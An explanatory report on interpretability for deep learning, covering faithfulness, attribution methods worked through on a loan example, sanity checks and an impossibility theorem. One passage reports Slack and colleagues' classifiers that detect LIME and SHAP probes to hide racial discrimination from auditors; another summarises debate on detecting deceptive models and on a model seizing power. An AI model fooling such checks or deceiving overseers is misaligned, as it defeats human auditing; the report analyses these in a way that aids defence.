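# Principles for making the decisions of deep learning models interpretable to people

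## What researchers wanted explanations to do around 2023

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of computer models understandable to people. Many researchers call it explainable AI. The problem predates deep learning but was easier in earlier programs. MYCIN, a medical program from the early 1970s, diagnosed blood infections with rules its programmers wrote by hand, so it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Deep learning models contain no such rules. Their designers choose a general form, an automatic procedure fills in the numbers (thousands in a small model, a trillion in some of the largest), and nobody writes down what each number is for.

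Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the demand for explanations arises because models are trained to predict accurately, while the people who deploy them also care about things that accuracy doesn't measure. He cited a model from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the hospital records, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to treat first, these patients would have received less care. To find this problem, a person has to see what the prediction is based on, because the accuracy score doesn't reveal it.

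### From an input to a decision

A deep network takes in a list of numbers. For a loan application these might be the applicant's income, her debts, the age of her accounts and a code for her profession. The first layer of the network consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, the unit numbered j computes

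hⱼ = max(0, wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ)

where the w's are its weights and b is its constant. The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, the third with the outputs of the second, and so on; "deep" refers to the number of layers. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible output. In the loan case there need be only one score, and the lender refuses the application if it falls below a threshold.

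The weights start out as random numbers. The training procedure runs the network on past cases with known outcomes and measures the error. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. After enough repetitions the network predicts well. Nothing in the procedure requires any unit to stand for something that people have a word for.

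A very small network with 40 inputs, two layers of 100 units each and one output has 14,301 weights and constants, and a single decision takes 14,100 multiplications. Someone who needed five seconds for each multiplication would have the score in about twenty hours, but she would still not know why the applicant failed. She would also have intermediate results, such as a value of 2.7 for unit 58 in the second layer, that mean nothing to her or anyone else. The calculation for an accepted applicant has the same steps in the same order, with different numbers.

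Lipton's strictest standard for a transparent model is that a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. A looser standard is that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Even the toy network fails both. He did not think simpler kinds of model pass automatically, either. A linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, becomes unreadable with enough of them, and even a readable weight can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's standards and still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

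An explanation that a person can understand has to leave out nearly all of the model's computation, and whoever produces it may choose the wrong parts to keep.

### A refused loan

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, gave an example in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). A complex algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, but the letter she receives gives the reason as "insufficient projected income". Banks do give reasons like this, and the lender may even treat profession as a rough guide to future earnings, but the letter doesn't tell her that her profession led to the rejection.

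Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a person, and faithfulness is the degree to which it correctly describes what produced the model's output. This letter is plausible but unfaithful, so the applicant may find a better-paid job in the same profession, apply again and be refused again. An official who checks the lender's letters for discrimination will find nothing suspicious in hers. A letter that said "we refused you because you are a florist" would be faithful, but most readers would find it hard to believe. The CFPB's position was that the lender must still state the actual reason.

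Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confuse whether an explanation is convincing with whether it reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model worked. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome, since the judge will act on it.

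The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025 (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025), though the withdrawal is not necessarily final (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). The CFPB's official commentary to Regulation B, the rule that the circular interpreted, also requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it does not oblige the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

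A lender could produce the bad letter innocently. Suppose its network is already in use, and it trains a second program on loan officers' old letters to write the text for each refusal. Each letter is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision produced by applying a method to a model after training. The program will sound like a loan officer, but nothing ensures that its letters reflect what the network's weights compute. Other post-hoc methods draw more directly on the model. An input attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, and it might well give the profession the highest score.

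Alternatively, the lender could replace the network with a model that awards points for six named factors. The reasons for a refusal are then the factors on which the applicant lost the most points. Such a model is interpretable by design, meaning that parts of its own computation serve as the explanation. That explanation is faithful because the model only adds up points for the six factors, but faithfulness is not guaranteed when a deep network merely contains a readable part. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. Their example is attention, the set of weights by which many language models mix information from different words. Researchers at first took these weights for a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

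*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Cynthia Rudin of Duke University and her co-authors, argues that review papers had all failed to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model.

### Been Kim's letter for 2023

The AI newsletter *The Batch* published hopes for 2023 from Yoshua Bengio, Been Kim, Douwe Kiela, Reza Zadeh and Alon Halevy. Bengio hoped for models that reason with high-level concepts, and Kiela hoped for less hype and better evaluation. In *A Scientific Approach to Interpretability*, Kim, then a research scientist at Google Brain, asked for much less flashy work, in which researchers go back to the basics and study models as objects of scientific inquiry.

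In her account, the field grew out of a wish for machines that people can ask what they decided and why. The tools provide much less than that. A typical one takes an image and a classifier and returns a weight for each pixel, meant to show how important the pixel was, and the definition of importance varies from tool to tool.

Kim had four complaints about what these tools had turned out to do:

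- They produce explanations for an untrained network that nobody can tell apart from those for a trained one.
- Their explanations often change after a small change to the input, even though the output stays the same.
- There is not much causal relationship between the model's output and the explanation of it.
- Good explanations do not necessarily have a good influence on how people use the model.

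The letter is short and gives no figures, and its complaints differ in force. The one about untrained networks nearly disqualifies any tool it applies to, because the tool's output cannot depend on anything the network learned. Instability is weaker evidence, because two nearly identical inputs may take different routes through a network to the same output, and then the explanation should change. The last complaint is of a different kind, since a perfectly accurate explanation can still be of no use to the person who reads it.

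Explanations can also help people when the advice they accompany is partly wrong. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), a report on a talk that Kim gave some months earlier, describes an experiment in which people played a cook in a busy kitchen and received advice from a machine, some of it wrong. Advice given with its purpose ("chop tomatoes for the pasta sauce") still helped when it contained errors. Errors reduced the usefulness of bare instructions more.

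Kim blamed researchers' practice of building tools by trial and error. A researcher has an intuition, for instance that people would find weights on chunks of an image easier to read than weights on single pixels, and builds a tool around it. She did not want to give this up. She compared it to clinical trials, which are indispensable for developing drugs but work alongside biology and genetics, sciences that supply fundamental principles even though they are full of gaps. On this view, interpretability had the experiments but lacked the underlying science. The comparison may be too favorable to interpretability, because a drug trial has an outcome that everyone accepts, whether patients get better, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg had found no consistent formal definition even of faithfulness.

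Kim proposed looking for the principles by studying models as other disciplines study human beings, but she did not say what the principles are. Her one example of the kind of result she had in mind was a Tübingen team's finding that image networks rely more on texture than on shape. Given this finding, anyone who sees an elephant's outline highlighted in an explanation should hesitate to conclude that the network used the outline. A general tendency of this sort, due to a model's architecture or the way engineers train it, is called an inductive bias.

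Kim then named the kinds of study that could produce such results. Researchers can observe a system, for instance by watching many interacting agents from a distance and inferring what behaviour emerges. They can run controlled studies, intervening in such a system to bring out behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden. They can also examine a model's internals, which she called surgery. Her example was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. According to AIhub, Kim and her colleagues worked with a world chess champion and charted when during training, and where in the network, human chess concepts such as the capture of the queen appear. Finally, researchers can analyse a model theoretically, which has no counterpart in the study of people and is possible because a model consists of mathematics. Kim wrote that some of this work already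 drew on classical tools from statistics, physics, dynamical systems and signal processing, and that many tools from other fields remained to be explored.

Engineering still has a place in this plan because methods that work well in practice give theorists something to explain. After convolutional networks (which apply the same small filter across a whole image) performed so well in 2012, many papers examined why convolutions help. The goal was still dialogue, which is much more ambitious than sending a borrower an honest letter. In her 2022 talk, Kim used the example of the match between AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators called the program's 37th move in one game very strange, and it changed the course of that game. Kim wanted people to be able to ask about the move and learn from the answer, in a shared language that would probably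 resemble no human language and would differ from task to task.

### Other hopes, and a doubt

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that explanations of black boxes are often unreliable, and called instead for models restricted enough in form to provide their own explanations. In their 2023 lecture slides, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Barnett and colleagues again called for such models in high-stakes decisions, "if possible". They also argued that interpretability does not necessarily create trust, as is often claimed in its favor, but lets people decide whether to trust a model, and they may well decide not to.

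In *Directions in Interpretability*, a talk given in Tübingen in March 2023, the computer vision researcher Ruth Fong said that the field had spent its first decade mainly trying to understand and approximate one family of image classifiers (Fong, 2023). She wanted researchers to develop methods with the people who would use them, measure whether those people can use them, and package the tools for others. She and her colleagues had interviewed twenty users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. All of them wanted practical information, such as how confident the app was and what its limits were, but only the AI experts and the keenest birders cared how the system worked inside. The users meant to use explanations to understand the app's outputs, judge how far to trust it, get better at identifying birds themselves, change their own behaviour so that the app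 would do better, and give its developers feedback.

Chris Olah's circuits programme aimed to reverse engineer a network completely, which few of those birders would have had any use for. It analyses networks in terms of features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, and circuits, which are the subsets of parts and connections that carry out a particular computation. With a full inventory of these, a developer could in principle go through a model and check that it contains nothing dangerous, a prospect safety researchers called enumerative safety.

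In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) doubted that interpretability research would make AI safer. He argued that whatever one hopes to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. Researchers had usually discovered surprising behaviour by testing models from outside, and had looked for the internal mechanism afterwards. Many people in the field were motivated by the goal of detecting deception. To assess progress towards it, Segerie used Evan Hubinger's list of eight levels of interpretability technology. Only the two highest levels would help against a deceptive model, and Segerie put the field at level two. He also cited an argument of Hubinger's that better tools would not answer, which is that a model might seize power if it got the chance but contain no plan to do so beforehand, just as a robot that cleans a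 factory contains no plan for what it would do in a jungle.

Replies to the post mostly defended the field's prospects rather than its record. Richard Ngo objected to judging new science by the post's standard, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, though he granted that junior researchers probably flocked to interpretability too much. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described his company's work as a bet that new tools would make new safety techniques possible. Ngo's point seems right about whether the research should exist at all, but it is less help to someone who must choose between this work and other safety work now. In a later review of his own post, Segerie conceded that sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's internal activity into readable features, had worked better than he expected, and that "out of reach" was now a little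 too strong for the detection of deception. He still could not name a technique from this line of work that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task.

### Four questions for any explanation

Researchers wanted different things from explanations, so an explanation that satisfied one might be worthless to another. Most of their disagreements fall under four questions.

Is the explanation true of the model? The borrower's letter fails here, and so do the tools in the first of Kim's complaints.

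Researchers wanted explanations to cover enough of a decision, because an explanation can be true and still describe only a small part of what happened. In another reply to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's post, Ryan Greenblatt discussed a well-known piece of circuits research on the parts of an image network that detect curves. He estimated that it accounted for about half of those parts' effect on the error that training reduces. But the later gains in training take by far the most compute, so he estimated that the explanation captured probably well under a tenth of the training's work.

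*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) separates whether a person can use an explanation from whether the explanation is faithful. It approaches the first question through simulatability, which is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs. To avoid the cost of human participants, researchers now often replace them with a language model, but the paper's subtitle warns that the language model can bypass the explanation altogether.

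Researchers wanted explanations that would still work as models grew. Greenblatt estimated how long a complete explanation would be if human concepts could compress a model a thousandfold, which he thought was about the most one could hope for. For a model with a trillion weights, the explanation would be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

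## Scoring the inputs that led to a decision

An input attribution for a loan application consists of a score for the income, one for the profession and so on. For a photograph, it consists of a score for every pixel, which software usually displays as a heatmap over the picture. An input can contribute to an output in several senses, and the common methods give different scores even for functions small enough to work out by hand.

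Suppose an applicant's mother guarantees a share x₁ of her loan, and her brother guarantees a share x₂. The lender's model outputs how much of the loan the two guarantees cover, which can't be more than all of it:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Both relatives guarantee the full amount, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. With no guarantees the output would be 0.

### Five methods and one loan

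The gradient has one number per input, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that input alone changes slightly. At (1, 1) the guarantees add up to twice the loan, so a slightly smaller guarantee doesn't change the output, and both numbers are 0. Some methods multiply each number by the value of its input, which also gives 0 here.

Gradients in deep networks are also noisy. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) ran the image network VGG-16 on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the network's "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself. The SmoothGrad method reduces this noise by averaging the gradient over many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added.

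Another approach is to remove one input and measure how far the output drops:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with input i at its baseline)

One way to score an input is to replace it with a baseline, a value that stands for its absence, and measure how much the model's output drops. For a guarantee, the natural baseline is 0. Suppose a mother and brother each guarantee all of a debt, and the model's output is 1. If the brother withdraws, the mother still covers the whole debt and the output stays at 1, so his score is 1 − 1 = 0. Her score is 0 for the same reason. With images, researchers often cover a patch with a grey square and record how much the output drops.

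Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x̃ to the actual input x:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̃ + t(x − x̃)) dt

At point t on this line, each relative guarantees a share t of the loan. Until t reaches 0.5, the two guarantees together fall short of the full loan, so raising either one raises the output by the same amount and the gradient is 1. Beyond that point the loan is fully covered and the gradient is 0. Integrating the gradient along the line gives each guarantee a score of 0.5. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

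Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the players who earned it. The inputs arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for what it adds on arrival, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. Here v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. If the mother's guarantee comes first, it adds 1 and the brother's adds 0. If the brother's comes first, it adds 1 and the mother's adds 0, so each scores 0.5. For a network with 40 inputs, the sum for each input runs over about 550 billion sets. SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, therefore estimates the values from a sample of these sets. It usually fills in the missing inputs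 with values from other cases in the training data.

LIME replaces the network with a linear model that imitates it around one input. It generates many altered versions ξ of the input, runs the network on each, and picks the weights v that minimise the average of

[ f(ξ) − (v₀ + v₁ξ₁ + … + vₙξₙ) ]²

The score of input i is vᵢxᵢ. If all the altered versions lie very close to (1, 1), the output is always 1 and both guarantees score 0. If the altered versions are instead the four combinations of full and absent guarantees, weighted equally, each guarantee scores 0.5, and the linear model is off by 0.25 on each combination. Samek and colleagues write the formula without the constant v₀, which raises each guarantee's score on the same four combinations to two thirds.

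| Method | What the score measures | Score of each guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change in this input | 0 |
| Removal of one input | Loss if this input alone were absent | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Effect of tiny changes, added up as all inputs grow together from the baseline | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | What this input adds on arrival, averaged over all orders | 0.5 |
| LIME, close versions | Slope of a linear model fitted near the input | 0 |
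| LIME, full or absent inputs | Slope of a linear model fitted to all four combinations | 0.5 |

Each of these scores suits a different question. If the brother wants to know whether he can safely withdraw, the 0 from removal is the right answer. If the family wants to share out the credit for the loan, 0.5 each is reasonable. People can go wrong when they use the answer to one question to answer another. After seeing two zeros, both relatives could decide to withdraw, and then nothing would cover the loan. Someone who sees a score of 0.5 might think that the applicant would lose half her cover if her brother withdrew, when she would lose none.

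Camburu (2020) argued in her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, that researchers tend to assume a prediction has a single true explanation in terms of its inputs, when there is often more than one. She contrasted Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest sets of inputs that secure the output by themselves. If either a mother's or a brother's guarantee is enough to get a loan approved, each guarantee is such a subset. Camburu also argued that two widespread classes of method implicitly target different kinds of explanation, and that sometimes neither kind gives a complete view of the decision.

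In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called conflicts between attribution methods "the disagreement problem". They compared popular methods on the same predictions and interviewed data scientists, who often ran into such conflicts at work and settled them by rules of thumb. Some of these conflicts may not need settling, as in the loan example, because the methods measure different things. But this doesn't much help a data scientist who only wanted to know which inputs mattered and never chose a more specific question.

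### What stands for an absent input

Any method that removes inputs needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose the lender uses a typical applicant as the baseline, and typical applicants have two relatives who each guarantee half the loan. The output at this baseline, (0.5, 0.5), is already 1, so integrated gradients and Shapley values now give both guarantees 0, even though neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

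Many inputs have no value that means "absent". A debt of zero, for example, describes a real borrower who is fairly attractive to lenders. For images, researchers often use a black picture as the baseline. But integrated gradients multiply by xᵢ − x̃ᵢ, so a completely black pixel always scores 0, even if the network recognised a cat by its black fur.

Replacing a feature with a baseline value can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a lender's network takes in the age of an applicant's oldest account and the number of years she has been paying her mortgage. If she has been paying it for ten years, setting the account age to zero describes someone with a ten-year-old mortgage who opened her first account today. Training reduced the network's errors on real applicants, so there is no reason to expect a sensible output for this one. The method still subtracts that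 output from the real score, so the importance it assigns to account age may be meaningless.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that when a missing word is replaced with a usual stand-in, such as a vector of zeros or a random word, the measured effect reflects how the model extrapolates, which may differ from the role the word played. They also object to using gradients as a substitute for removal, because a gradient predicts the effect of a large change only if the model is roughly linear over that change, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. They propose masking parts of the input during training so that the model learns what to do without them. They built a language model this way, so they are not neutral about the alternatives, but their objections hold regardless of how well that model works.

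SHAP replaces removed inputs with values from real cases, but this helps only partly. Each value is realistic, but together they may describe an unrealistic case, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years of experience as a surgeon. Samek and colleagues mention a similar improvement for images, in which a generative model fills the removed region with plausible content instead of a grey square, though the result then depends on what the model generates.

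In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues used this weakness to build classifiers that cause LIME and SHAP to produce misleading scores. Each classifier contains a detector that distinguishes real cases from the artificial ones these methods generate. The classifier discriminates by race on real cases but uses a harmless input to decide artificial ones. Because the methods calculate their scores largely from artificial cases, the harmless input can appear to drive the decisions. An official who checked a lender's model with LIME or SHAP could approve it even though it rejected people because of their race. She would probably do better to submit pairs of realistic applications that differ only in race and compare the outputs.

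### Heatmaps of randomised networks

Been Kim's complaint that some tools give the same explanations for trained and untrained networks goes back to an experiment she worked on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input. At each stage they made new heatmaps and checked how far the pixels kept their order of importance. If a heatmap depends on what the network has learned, it should change as the learned weights are replaced. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes.

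When researchers randomised the network, plain gradients changed, and so did the heatmaps from GradCAM, which are coarser and come from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced the same heatmaps however much of the network they randomised.

Integrated gradients were harder to judge. A bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomization, although the signed rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero once the top layers were random, because the signs of the scores had changed so much. The method multiplies by the input, so the outline appears whatever the weights are. Someone who looked only at the picture could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

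In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The researchers also compared such heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing routine that marks sharp transitions without using a trained model, and found them strikingly similar.

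Kim's letter criticized interpretability tools in general, but her own experiment supports the criticism only for some of them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the case further by showing that the result depends on the data and the task. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. One model had to predict a shape and another a digit. On these tasks, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their heatmaps differed visibly from those for a random network. The choice of images probably matters because, in a photograph of a single bird, almost any method that highlights conspicuous shapes will highlight the bird.

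So guided backpropagation is perhaps not as bad as the 2018 results suggested. But passing the test is only weak evidence that a heatmap explains a model's decision. A program that coloured pixels according to the last digit of each weight would also pass, without explaining anything about the decision. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to the heatmaps of a new image model, HiT, and found that they changed a great deal when the weights were random. The paper took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the result doesn't show that.

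### The impossibility theorem

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change. If her income has a positive score, she may conclude that a higher income would have improved her chances. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, the scores alone cannot guarantee such an inference.

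The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline (or minus the average output, if the baseline is a set of cases). It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

A model with one input is enough to show the problem. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), regardless of the model's outputs between those points. The models f(x) = x and f(x) = min(3x, 2 − x) therefore both give the input a score of 1, although the first rises steadily and the second climbs to 1.5 at x = 0.5 before falling to 1 at x = 1. To increase the output, an applicant should raise the input under the first model and lower it under the second. Linearity extends the problem to models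 with many inputs, because such a curve can be one of the functions that the model adds up.

In general, for any behaviour near the input and any score whatever, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model that has both. They bend the function somewhere else until the score comes out as required. Now take any rule that guesses from the scores whether the output rises or falls with an input. Let a be the probability that the rule recognises a rising model, and b the probability that it recognises a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. The theorem states that

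a + b ≤ 1

and a coin toss already achieves a + b = 1. The same limit applies to guesses about whether the output responds to an input at all.

The proof rests on two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously over some range, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. This is nearly always true in practice, since a black image is far from any photograph. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave in the specified way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this assumption. Linear models do not, and for them all of these methods correctly identify how the output responds.

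The theorem does not show that SHAP fails on the networks people actually train, because a and b refer to the least favourable models, which training might avoid. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five standard tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and took 20 test cases. For each input, they made 20 copies of the case, varying that input by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. They then tried to predict from the attributions whether the output would rise and whether it would change much.

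SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tables, presumably because those networks were simple. On images, every method was near chance. The image results are less worrying than the table results, because the researchers tested ten individual pixels per image and few people need to know what one pixel does, whereas a borrower would look for advice in a table of named inputs.

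Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. The rule may have had no effect, but Shapley values near zero don't guarantee that.

Several things remain possible. For a small enough neighbourhood, the plain gradient reliably separates inputs that the output responds to from inputs that it doesn't. For larger changes, one can simply try them out on the model. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and the question is whether moving the input by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n runs at random points never raise a false alarm, and that they detect a real effect with probability of at least

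1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Five runs detect a 1% change in the output 92% of the time, for a 5% change in the input and L = 1. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels require roughly 20,000 runs, which is still feasible for a small network, but someone has to choose beforehand which ten pixels to vary.

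### Attribution for a defined task

Defenders of input attribution can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the methods work when the user has a defined task and picks a method that suits it. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend starting from the task. Some evidence supports the defenders. In the images with several objects, the experimenters knew which object determined the label, and the heatmaps highlighted it. Camburu also cites the original work on LIME, in which people without training in machine learning used explanations to pick out words whose removal would improve an untrustworthy text classifier.

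*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) proposes an attribution method for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to mix information between them. Heatmaps for these networks often contain grid patterns that come from the patches and are unrelated to the picture. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, chose the paper as one of 536 for special attention, out of 23,918 submissions.

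DAVE starts from the observation that each layer of a vision transformer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, then adds a constant. The layer's gradient therefore has two parts: the weights applied to this image, and how those weights would change if the image changed slightly. Wróbel and colleagues consider the second part a source of instability and discard it.

In the example of the two guarantees, min(1, x₁ + x₂) equals the sum multiplied by a factor of 1/(x₁ + x₂) when the sum is greater than 1. At (1, 1) this factor is 0.5, and the gradient of 0 consists of 0.5 from the factor itself and −0.5 from the change in the factor. DAVE drops the second part, so each guarantee scores 0.5. But if a network computes the same function as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), the max is zero at (1, 1), all of the output comes from the constant, and each guarantee scores 0. DAVE's result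 therefore depends on how the network carries out the computation, whereas gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values depend only on the outputs. That could help someone who wants to understand the network's workings, but not someone who wants to know what would happen if a pixel changed, because DAVE discards part of that information.

DAVE then repeats this calculation on 50 altered copies of the image. It flips some of them horizontally, rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to a tenth of the image's size and adds noise. It reverses each flip, rotation and shift in the resulting weights, averages the weights, and multiplies the average by the original image. Grid patterns in the weights don't move with the image, so averaging largely cancels them out.

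To evaluate the heatmaps, Wróbel and colleagues put four photographs of different things into a two-by-two grid and made a heatmap for one of them. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that photograph's quarter of the grid. A heatmap spread evenly over the grid would score 25%.

| Network | Integrated gradients | Best earlier method | DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 39.9% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
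| DeiT-B | 36.1% | 55.5% | 63.5% |
| DeiT-III-B | 31.7% | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| DINO | 37.0% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

DAVE does better than the earlier methods on this defined task, by a wide margin on two of the four networks, but between a third and a half of its positive attribution still lands on photographs of something else. Integrated gradients, a method people still use in medicine and chemistry, does only moderately better than spreading the attribution evenly.

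Wróbel and colleagues also measured how much of the positive attribution fell inside a box people had drawn around the object. DAVE scored best on three of the four networks and slightly below an earlier method on ViT-B. This measure has a serious flaw, because a heatmap can score well by marking the object even if the network didn't use it. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a heatmap that wrongly marked the boat would score higher than one that correctly marked the water.

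A third test deletes pixels, starting with those that DAVE scored lowest, and checks whether the network stays confident. Its confidence fell less than with most other methods. But the test deletes a pixel by setting it to zero, so after a few steps the network is processing images with many pixels missing, and the objection to arbitrary baselines applies to the test too. Wróbel and colleagues report no test with randomised weights and no study with users.

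Rzeczpospolita quoted Dawid Rymarczyk, one of DAVE's developers, as saying that in high-risk uses the method could help experts judge whether a model relies on relevant features or on accidental artefacts. Researchers could test this directly by training a network on X-rays in which a watermark reveals the diagnosis, removing the watermark to confirm that the network depends on it, and checking whether the heatmap highlights the watermark. The published experiments use ordinary networks and photographs with no planted artefacts.

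## What makes an explanation faithful and how to test it

A test with a planted watermark works because the experimenters know beforehand what the network depends on. For most decisions nobody knows this, so researchers have to test faithfulness without a right answer to compare the explanation with.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject testing whether explanations help people do better at a task. As a counterexample, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would trust the right answers more and do better, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the answers.

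We can test an explanation by intervening on the model, which means deliberately changing an input or an internal value to see how the output responds. If the explanation implies that a word mattered, removing the word should change the output.

Researchers who run such experiments often look for a counterexample and usually find one. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is inevitable because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. They expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful method. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and to say when it is faithful enough for practical use.

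A yes-or-no test can also be too easy to pass. One such test, by Pepa Atanasova and colleagues, inserts a word into a question. If this changes a language model's answer, the model's written explanation should mention the word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, noticed that an explanation that repeats the whole question always passes this test. They instead measured how much each inserted word shifted the probabilities of the answers, and correlated this with whether the explanation mentioned the word.

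The two measures ranked the same explanations differently. With the largest Llama 2 model, from 2023, explanations for common-sense quiz questions omitted the decisive word in 24% of cases, the lowest rate among three datasets. But the correlation was only 0.08, because these explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question whether or not those parts affected the answer. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the omission rate was 29%, but the correlation was higher, at 0.41.

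### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs break faithfulness down into testable conditions. Under their definition, whether an explanation is faithful depends on the chosen set of interventions, the tolerance for error and the minimum share of the output that the explanation must account for.

The first condition, nativeness, is that the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) studied a network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. They trained 8,922 linear models, one per code, to predict the network's outputs from the words in a summary. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with the network's, and the researchers called these models "quite faithful". But the network doesn't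 use the linear models' word weights. Even a substitute model that matched the network's output on every summary, original or altered, would fail nativeness, though it could meet all the other conditions.

Agreement is the condition that the explanation correctly predicts what interventions do:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

Here Δ is the observed change in the logit, Δ̂ is the change the explanation implies before anyone runs the experiment, and ξ is the tolerance. In the example of the mother's and brother's guarantees, the Shapley values of 0.5 each are off by 0.5 if only the brother withdraws his guarantee. They can still meet the other four conditions: the guarantees are inputs to the model, the lender's past cases include applicants without guarantors, the names are accurate, and the scores add up to the whole output.

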